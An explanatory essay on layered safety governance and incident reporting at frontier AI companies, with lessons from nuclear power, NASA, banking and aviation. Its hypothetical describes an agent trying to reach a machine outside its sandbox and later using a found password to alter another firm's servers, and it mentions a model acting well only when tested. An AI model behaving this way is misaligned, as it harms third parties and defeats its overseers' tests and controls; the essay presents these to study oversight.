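# Safety governance and incident reporting at frontier AI companies

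## What is layered safety governance at an AI lab?

Layered safety governance is an arrangement in which a frontier AI developer, also known as an AI lab, divides the oversight of risks among several bodies and procedures, so that each may catch what the others miss. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops frontier models, which are general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of such developers.

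At a frontier AI company, the internal layers typically include the teams that build and test a model, a safety committee, the senior executives and the board of directors. Regulators and hired auditors provide oversight from outside. These groups consider the same model at different times and with different information, as a hypothetical case can show.

### One release decision

An imaginary company has just trained a model and plans to launch it in three weeks as an agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Customers will use it to find and repair flaws in their software, but a model that can repair flaws may also be able to exploit them. The company has a safety framework, a published policy that lists the risks it tests for and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of danger, called a capability threshold.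 The model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it can break into 20 of 40 practice systems without help, in which case only vetted customers may use it.

The training team is the first to work with the model and knows it best. During one training run, the agent tried to connect to a machine outside its sealed environment, and a firewall blocked the attempt. This was a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety boundary, though laws and companies define the term differently. An engineer logged the blocked connection as a configuration bug and took no further action. The research lead could delay the model's release, but she also has a launch date to meet.

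The testers get the model for ten days. It breaks into 17 of the 40 systems, and they suspect it would break into more than 20 with better tools and more time. They have never seen the training team's log and cannot stop the launch. They can escalate a finding, which means passing it up to someone with the authority to act on it, and they put their doubt in writing.

The safety committee receives a four-page summary, with the score on the first page and the doubt on the third. It can recommend a delay or ask for more tests, but it recommends release with extra monitoring. The chief executive reads one page. He also knows, as the committee does not, that a rival will launch a similar product within the month and that two large contracts depend on the date. He approves the release, though he could have refused it, and in this company he could also have approved it against the committee's advice.

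The board hears at its next meeting that the model "tested below threshold". The board formally has the most power in the company because it can replace the chief executive. But in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Real companies divide these powers in various ways. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, let the board overrule management on some safety decisions.

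The regulator knows even less, because it sees only what the law requires the company to send and what appears in the press. It can usually reject a decision only after the company has acted on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

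People at each higher level had more authority but knew less. Nobody who could have refused the release had heard of the blocked connection, and nobody had considered it together with the score of 17. Six weeks after launch, the company has an incident when an agent working for a customer finds a stored password, uses it to enter another firm's servers and changes files there.

### Defence in depth

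The practice of stacking safeguards is much older than AI, and nuclear engineers worked out an unusually explicit version of it. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels:

- Conservative design and good construction prevent failures.
- Control and surveillance systems catch abnormal operation.
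- Engineered safety systems handle the accidents that the designers foresaw.
- Accident management limits the severe ones that they did not.
- Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radiation that escapes.

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant generally performs worse and less predictably once it has left its normal state.

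The advisory group attached the condition that having several levels does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. The hypothetical safety committee made roughly this mistake when it accepted ten days of testing because monitoring would follow.

The levels must also be independent of one another. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it, so designers physically separate the backup systems. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. The invented company was vulnerable to one because the committee, the chief executive and the board all relied on the same score from the same ten days of tests when they reviewed the release. If the tests understated what the model could do, all three reviews failed.

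Institutions, like machines, can share a fault. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) applies the layering principle to the nuclear industry, its regulator and the public, and uses the Fukushima Daiichi accident as a warning. Japan had an advanced industry and an experienced regulator, and international reviewers had examined its regulatory system in 2007. But the organisations involved all assumed that the plants were safe enough, so they tended not to challenge one another, and another body with the same assumption would have added very little protection.

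### The Swiss cheese picture

Most people now picture layered defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defensive layer to a slice whose holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

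Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers build in, often long before anything goes wrong. Nearly every accident, he argued, combines the two. The engineer who filed the blocked connection as a bug committed an active failure, and retraining him would prevent one repetition of it. The latent conditions were that nobody outside the team read the log, that management had fixed the launch date before anyone planned the tests, and that each summary was shorter than the last. Reason argued that a company can find and repair such conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. Near misses are "free lessons" about where the holes are,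 provided that somebody collects them.

A weakness of the Swiss cheese picture is that, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes, it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Launch pressure is not random, because it pushes the research lead, the committee and the chief executive in the same direction. Reason's concept of latent conditions partly addresses this, since it recognizes that one management decision can open holes in many layers. A harder case is an AI model that detects when it is being tested and follows its instructions only then, a possibility Schuett raises in his paper on internal audit. Such a model would pass through every layer that relied on test results.

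### The three lines model

Many firms use the three lines model to divide among three separate groups the responsibilities that defence in depth leaves unassigned. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the standard version, and the model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line provides risk expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the other two and reports to the board.

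"Internal audit" here means a standing function that is independent of senior management. Other checks that a company runs on itself do not count. Schuett explains its use by comparing it with the work of the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that account.

In his earlier paper, Schuett maps the model onto AI companies. The first line starts with the leads of individual projects at a research lab, or the managers of AI products at a large technology company, and ends with the executive in charge of research or product development. The second line consists of the risk management, legal and compliance teams. Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely regard risk management as their job. The third line is internal audit. Schuett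 found in 2022 that most large technology companies had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, and that research labs usually had none.

In the invented company, the research lead is plainly first line. The testers are second line only if they answer to someone other than her; if they work under her, nobody independent has challenged the model before it reaches the committee. The committee is second line because it advises and does not decide. The board sits above all the lines, and the regulator sits outside them. Nobody did the work of the third line. An internal auditor could have done it without repeating the break-in tests, just by asking who reads the training log, why testing lasted ten days, and whether the testers' doubt ever reached the chief executive.

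*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits by what they examine. A model-level audit checks, for instance, whether a test of dangerous capabilities reflects what the model actually does. A system-level audit examines access controls, logging and monitoring. A governance-level audit covers release gates, escalation and the power to override. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, since models and methods of attack keep changing. Governance audits cost less and stay useful longer. Yet Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that anyone was providing assurance about company-wide governance; outside evaluators mostly examined particular models and safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI pushes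 its signatories toward such assurance by requiring them to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although the model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence on risk covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics add that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and that extra layers can create false confidence because shared responsibility leaves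 nobody really in charge. Schuett still favours the model but openly rests his case on plausibility, which seems the right weight to give it. Someone whose job is to look for gaps might notice an unread log, for example, if that person is competent and the executives have not captured the audit team.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Once the agent has changed files on another firm's servers, the invented company faces tasks that people often group together as "incident reporting". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

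Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. In real time, engineers cut off the agent's access, preserve the logs and try to work out what it did, perhaps with outside lawyers and forensic consultants. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from the company to a public authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, generally voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments that needs no triggering event. For example, the company might tell its rivals how the agent came to use the password, so that they can look for the same behaviour in their own models.

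Confusing these tasks causes practical problems. A duty to report does not create the staff or procedures to respond. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. If a reporting deadline assumes that the company understands the cause, the company will send the authority guesses.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory reporting makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. The argument has force, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. Under such a system, no authority would have learned of the blocked connection. Other labs might have, because an agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers "capabilities of concern", including models' ability to act autonomously. But someone at the company would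 first have had to recognise the significance of the log entry.

### The two difficulties

Judging whether any of these layers work is harder than describing them. Safety specialists use lagging indicators, which count past harm, such as the number of incidents in a year. They also use leading indicators, which measure the state of safeguards or hazards before harm occurs, such as the share of blocked connections that someone outside the training team reviews within a week. On launch day, the invented company's lagging indicator was zero. Nobody tracked a leading indicator, but the share of blocked connections reviewed this way would also have been zero.

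The first difficulty is that serious failures are rare. A count of zero is equally consistent with sound layers and with layers whose holes have not yet lined up. Older industries can at least consult long records, but Schuett notes that many risks from frontier models have no precedent, so developers often have to rely on forecasts instead of historical data.

The second difficulty is that the causes of a failure are hard to establish. The agent may have entered the other firm's servers because of something in its training, because the customer left a password where the agent could find it, because the testers had only ten days, or because nobody read the log. Each explanation may be true, and each would require repairing a different layer. With only a few serious cases to compare, a company can repair the wrong layer and see no sign of the mistake for years.

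## How do high-hazard industries organise safety oversight?

Governments have ordered inquiries into serious failures in nuclear power, human spaceflight and banking. The investigators examined the overseers as well as the immediate causes, which included a faulty valve in nuclear power, foam in spaceflight and bad loans in banking. Many of their findings concern what each overseer had the power to do and who paid for its work.

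### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. In *Attitudes and Practices*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. It found problems among the operators, their management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for nuclear safety.

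The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed, on behalf of Congress, eight investigations of the accident. It reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing reactors.

The President's Commission wanted stricter government standards but also warned that a plant can meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It therefore told the industry to set and enforce its own standards. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants alongside the NRC.

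The NRC licenses and inspects plants, fines their owners and can order a shutdown. Congress sets its budget, most of which the agency recovers through mandatory fees on licence holders. INPO has no legal powers. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examines INPO closely as a possible model for the oil industry and explains how a private membership organisation became so influential.

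INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, where it watches the staff handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training and how managers correct known problems. INPO discourages checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes.

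After the team finishes, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting once a year, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it there. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades, but INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant.

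INPO's grades affect what nuclear plants pay for insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at each reactor site, a rule it added after Three Mile Island. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), one mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, underwrites essentially all such cover for American nuclear utilities. It charges plants with better grades less. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and as of the oil spill inquiry no utility had tried to leave.

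INPO's reputation dates largely from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied expert criticism and peer pressure, but the regulator ordered the shutdown, and more than three years passed between the first reports and the executives' departure.

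The inspected companies fund and govern INPO. Each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns. The board, made up mainly of chief executives, approves the budget, which was $99 million in 2010. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have asked whether such a body can be impartial. But the oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped the industry improve, and noted that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC and the plants also changed over the same period. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

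Internal audit has a weaker record in this industry. Federal law requires nuclear plants to run quality assurance programmes, in which internal auditors play a key part. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1998) monitored a group of plants and counted more than 200 reported problems in about a year. Plant workers found some of them, NRC inspectors found others, and some became obvious when equipment broke, but the auditors found none. The Union is a longstanding critic of the industry, and its figures do not include problems that the auditors prevented. But it attributed 44% of the problems to poor procedures, which auditors should be able to find.

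### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, traced the decision to launch partly to schedule pressure and to the lack of independent safety oversight at NASA. It recommended a safety office led by a senior official who would report to the head of the agency and have direct authority over safety work and enough staff to do it.

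NASA created the office that July but withheld much of the power. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the office's head never had direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that the programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them. Congress's auditors had criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review had called the safety organisation insufficiently independent. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Warwick reported that its chairman described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

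The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the safety organisation at each NASA centre, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers whose decisions they reviewed. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety officials at headquarters signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, but they could not do detailed analyses of their own, so the programme nearly always had more information in a dispute.

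Budget cuts and deadlines made this worse. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS in *Columbia Report Background* that the shuttle programme had lost 40% of its budget and 40% of its workforce during the 1990s. It was also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time. After cameras recorded the foam striking Columbia, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The board argued that a sound safety organisation would instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe. The engineers cut their briefing to 40 minutes, but it reached the team managing the mission as a three-minute item.

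### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which competent people come to accept a warning sign. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she examined years of NASA's records on the booster seals and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

Engineers first see something that the design does not allow, such as hot gas eroding a seal. They analyse it, find a margin of safety and classify the risk as acceptable. The next flight returns safely, and they treat this as evidence that they were right. When the damage recurs or gets a little worse, they compare it with the last case they accepted instead of the original design, so they eventually accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Each step follows the official procedure, and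 schedule pressure makes them more willing to accept the reassuring interpretation.

The Columbia board found the same pattern in 22 years of foam strikes. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but after many safe landings managers came to treat them as a maintenance issue. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam struck a booster rocket. The review before the next launch mostly restated earlier assessments. After that flight returned safely, the review for Columbia did not discuss the strike. NASA's problem database understated the trend because it recorded only strikes that someone had formally declared an anomaly. The programme had also waived its normal requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

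Disciplining the people involved does little to stop this process, because they are following the rules and mostly believe what they report. Someone outside the group has to keep applying the original standard. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

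The main example is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people. It splits responsibility for a submarine three ways. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, but they may choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved, and a safety authority checks that they comply. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes before 1963. The Navy has lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Other things also improved over those decades, but the difference is large enough to suggest that SUBSAFE helped.

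According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity after the Columbia accident, and an outside task group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the investigation board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. The next shuttle launched in July 2005 and shed a large piece of foam, so better oversight had not yet solved the physical problem.

### Banking's three lines

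Many large banks had versions of the three lines model before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Each bank paid the people in all three lines (business units, risk and compliance, and internal audit) and decided their promotions.

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that relied on the largest investment banks to assess much of their own risk. The banks failed to assess how a sharp fall in house prices would affect their mortgage-backed securities. In 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the oil spill commission recounts in *Changing Business as Usual*.

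The most direct criticism of the three lines came from Britain. Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders were caught manipulating a benchmark interest rate. One of its reports covered HBOS, a large bank rescued in 2008. The immediate cause of the bank's failure was bad lending and a heavy dependence on borrowed money, but the commission also examined the people who should have restrained the lending. It found that successive heads of risk lacked experience in risk management, that they knew their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank, and that real power lay with the lending divisions.

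In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission extended the criticism to the industry, concluding that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. The model had blurred responsibility, because a business unit could assume that the risk staff would catch its mistakes. Banks had drawn the lines correctly on their organisation charts, but this made little difference because staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who earned the money, and much of their work had become form-filling.

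British banks kept the three lines after the inquiry, but Parliament made senior managers personally accountable. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had to hold a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area it covers. This addresses the complaint about blurred responsibility better than the complaint about status, because a head of risk with a clear job description can still lose an argument to the head of lending.

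### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

The inquiries assumed that better oversight would have helped, but Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied Three Mile Island, doubted that it always could. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

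Perrow also argued that safeguards can make things worse, because each one adds parts and interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. He also thought that tight coupling calls for strict central control, that complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, and that no organisation could provide both.

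In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which had far fewer serious failures than their hazards suggested. The researchers thought these organisations managed hazards reliably, so they called them high-reliability organisations and looked for the habits that set them apart. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched each critical operation. Leaders rewarded people who reported their own mistakes. Who had authority also depended on the situation. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can and must suspend landings if they see a danger.

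Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US military's handling of nuclear weapons because it looked like an easy case for the high-reliability view. The military had discipline and money, its leaders cared greatly about avoiding an accident, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. Perrow's theory would deserve to be taken seriously if it explained events even there.

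Sagan found many close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear he had mistaken for an intruder climbing a fence, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At one base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. Its crew was there to confirm whether the Soviet Union had attacked if the radar went silent. A crash at the station itself might have looked like an attack, so the flights added a way for war to start by mistake, even though they were meant as a safeguard.

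Sagan also found that the organisations learned less than the high-reliability view would predict. Officers had reasons to protect their units, so reports often blamed individuals or played down the danger. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's view, and that luck had played a larger part in the safe record than the military admitted. The Columbia board later used his phrase to say that NASA's managers had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success".

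La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a claim his group never made, that good habits guarantee safety. He said the group had only described how certain organisations did much better than theory predicted. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book and thought it strengthened his own theory by showing how group interests obstruct learning. In 2009 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and several colleagues criticised both camps for confusing reliability with safety. They pointed out that parts that each work exactly as designed can still cause an accident in combination.

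The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain evidence that seems to contradict it. A follower of Perrow can attribute a long safe record to luck, and a defender of high reliability can say that an organisation that fails had lost its good habits. The Columbia board used both theories. It based its description of a healthy safety culture on the work of high-reliability researchers and adopted Perrow's warning that adding protective layers is not always the best choice. That warning applies to layered governance at AI companies, where a new committee may lead the people below it to check less carefully.

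### Which conditions can AI companies meet?

Oversight worked best where the overseers were independent, understood the technology and could stop the work, and where the technology itself changed slowly.

Safety oversight can be independent even when the industry funds it, as utilities do for INPO and, through fees, for most of the NRC. Independence depended on whether the people under review could buy less oversight when it became inconvenient. NASA's shuttle managers could, whereas a utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance. AI companies are closer to the shuttle programme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give outside assessors access to confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The companies could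 copy INPO by paying a common body a fixed levy that no single company could withhold, perhaps in proportion to their computing power.

Technical competence is easier to copy. INPO matches industry salaries and borrows about 60 of its roughly 400 employees from its members, and AI companies could lend staff to an inspectorate in the same way. But even excellent AI inspectors would have a weaker basis for their judgements. A nuclear engineer can compare a plant with established designs and decades of operating records, whereas *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

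The authority to stop work is the easiest to introduce, because a company's board can grant it by resolution. A task force proposed a version for the space shuttle in 2002, the year before Columbia was lost. It wanted each launch to require three "keys", held by NASA, the main contractor and an independent safety body, so that any of them could prevent it. An AI company could similarly require a safety officer's approval for each release. HBOS's experience suggests that the officer would also need a secure job and a career that did not depend on the executives who wanted the release.

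Periodic inspections work best when technology is stable, but frontier AI companies are racing to replace their models. American nuclear plants use a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so an inspection's findings can stay useful for the two years until the next one. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling could adopt INPO's methods unchanged, partly because drilling technology and locations keep changing. AI changes faster still, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold, and that a new release or serious incident trigger a fresh review. Treating a technology as settled too early is dangerous. The Columbia board found that NASA treated the space shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still a developmental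 one.

Competition may be an even greater obstacle to an INPO for AI. In INPO's early years, most American utilities held regional monopolies, so they had little reason to hide good safety practices from one another. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that collective action raises more antitrust concerns for oil companies than for regulated utilities, and that oil companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. AI companies face both problems, since they compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. But the nuclear industry was also fragmented before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its members began to cooperate closely only after the accident threatened them all.

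## Do incident reporting systems make industries safer?

An incident reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that someone can fix the cause before it does more harm. It can reveal faults that inspectors miss, because the people who do the work see them every day. Aviation has the best-known system and English hospitals have one of the largest, and the two have had very different results.

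### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. As NASA's *ASRS* recounts, the United pilots told their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

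The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and penalises pilots who break its rules, opened a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. The reporting form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but most aviation organisations still opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss scheme from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the promised immunity after about a year, then abandoned the scheme because so few reports came in.

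The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. The FAA funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and NASA managed it. The system opened on 15 April 1976, and the volume of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun presents the rise as support for immunity. But the FAA's own programme had also offered immunity, so sending the reports to NASA instead probably mattered at least as much. By then, the main pilots' and controllers' associations had also agreed to recommend the system to their members.

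### How a report becomes a warning

Suppose a pilot mistakenly drops below her assigned altitude and nobody is hurt. She reports this on a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it, with names, to the responsible authorities. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes any other details that could identify her or anyone mentioned in the report. The FAA states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

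The returned strip is her proof that she reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from a controller, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
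- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Until 1979, a single report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, and that one airline was giving its pilots blank forms with instructions to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He proposed ending the waiver and keeping only the anonymity. Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee objected, and the compromise kept the waiver for the person who files. Eisenbraun notes that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA might have punished, but pilots are often unsure whether they have broken a rule, so the waiver may have encouraged many of the other reports.

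Once NASA has removed the names, analysts look for hazards and compare the report with earlier ones. In the 1970s a pilot flying visually at night near Las Vegas reported that controllers had directed him toward high ground and told him he could descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before they told him the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

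NASA cannot order such a change itself, so it sends alerts to whoever can. It also publishes research and a monthly newsletter of anonymous accounts. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued 8,150 alerts since the system opened, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA does not verify the reports, as it warns users in *ASRS Database Online*, so an alert identifies a possible problem for the recipient to investigate.

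### Investigation by a separate board

Operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it does not write or enforce aviation rules. The FAA enforces the rules and NASA receives confidential reports, so the work is divided among three agencies.

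An investigation can uncover facts that no participant could have reported. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how a controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner about 17 seconds before the impact. The cockpit recorder showed that someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew never heard those words, so they could not have reported the instruction even if they had survived. The investigators also ruled out other explanations, including fatigue, mechanical failure and a shortage of controllers.

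But the board investigates after people have died, and in this case the reporting system had already collected warnings. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. Homendy, who chairs the board, said that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". According to Gizmodo, 85 of the events were serious, and officials had reviewed near collisions case by case. Someone who reviews them one at a time can judge each one tolerable and miss that a helicopter route runs too close to a runway approach. Local controllers had noticed, but the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA did not act on their recommendations.

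### Hospital reporting in England

In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) in England tried to copy aviation and began to build a national database of patient safety incidents. Hospital staff reported falls, wrong doses, missed diagnoses and many other problems. By the late 2010s the database was receiving more than two million reports a year, many times more than the American aviation system. The NHS has since replaced the database with a newer one.

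The database still missed most incidents. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared staff's incident reports with a review of the case notes from 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. The two methods together found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54, or 17%. The case notes were incomplete too, since 21 incidents appeared only in the reports. Incidents harmed patients in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system picked up six of those.

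The proportion varies with the setting. In *An evaluation of adverse incident reporting* (1999), Stanhope, Crowley-Murphy and colleagues reviewed 500 deliveries at two London maternity units and found that staff had reported 48% of the serious incidents but only 15% of the minor ones. Both studies are old and together cover three hospital sites, so their percentages are weak evidence about English hospitals today.

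Lawton and Parker (2002), in *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*, surveyed 315 doctors, nurses and midwives in England and found doctors especially reluctant to report adverse events to a superior. This reluctance biases the record as well as shrinking it, because doctors make most of the mistakes in diagnosis and surgical judgement. Aviation has a milder version of the problem. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, found that the frequency of reports depended on the type of error behind the incident, and that opportunities to learn were scarcest when a pilot had made a poor decision.

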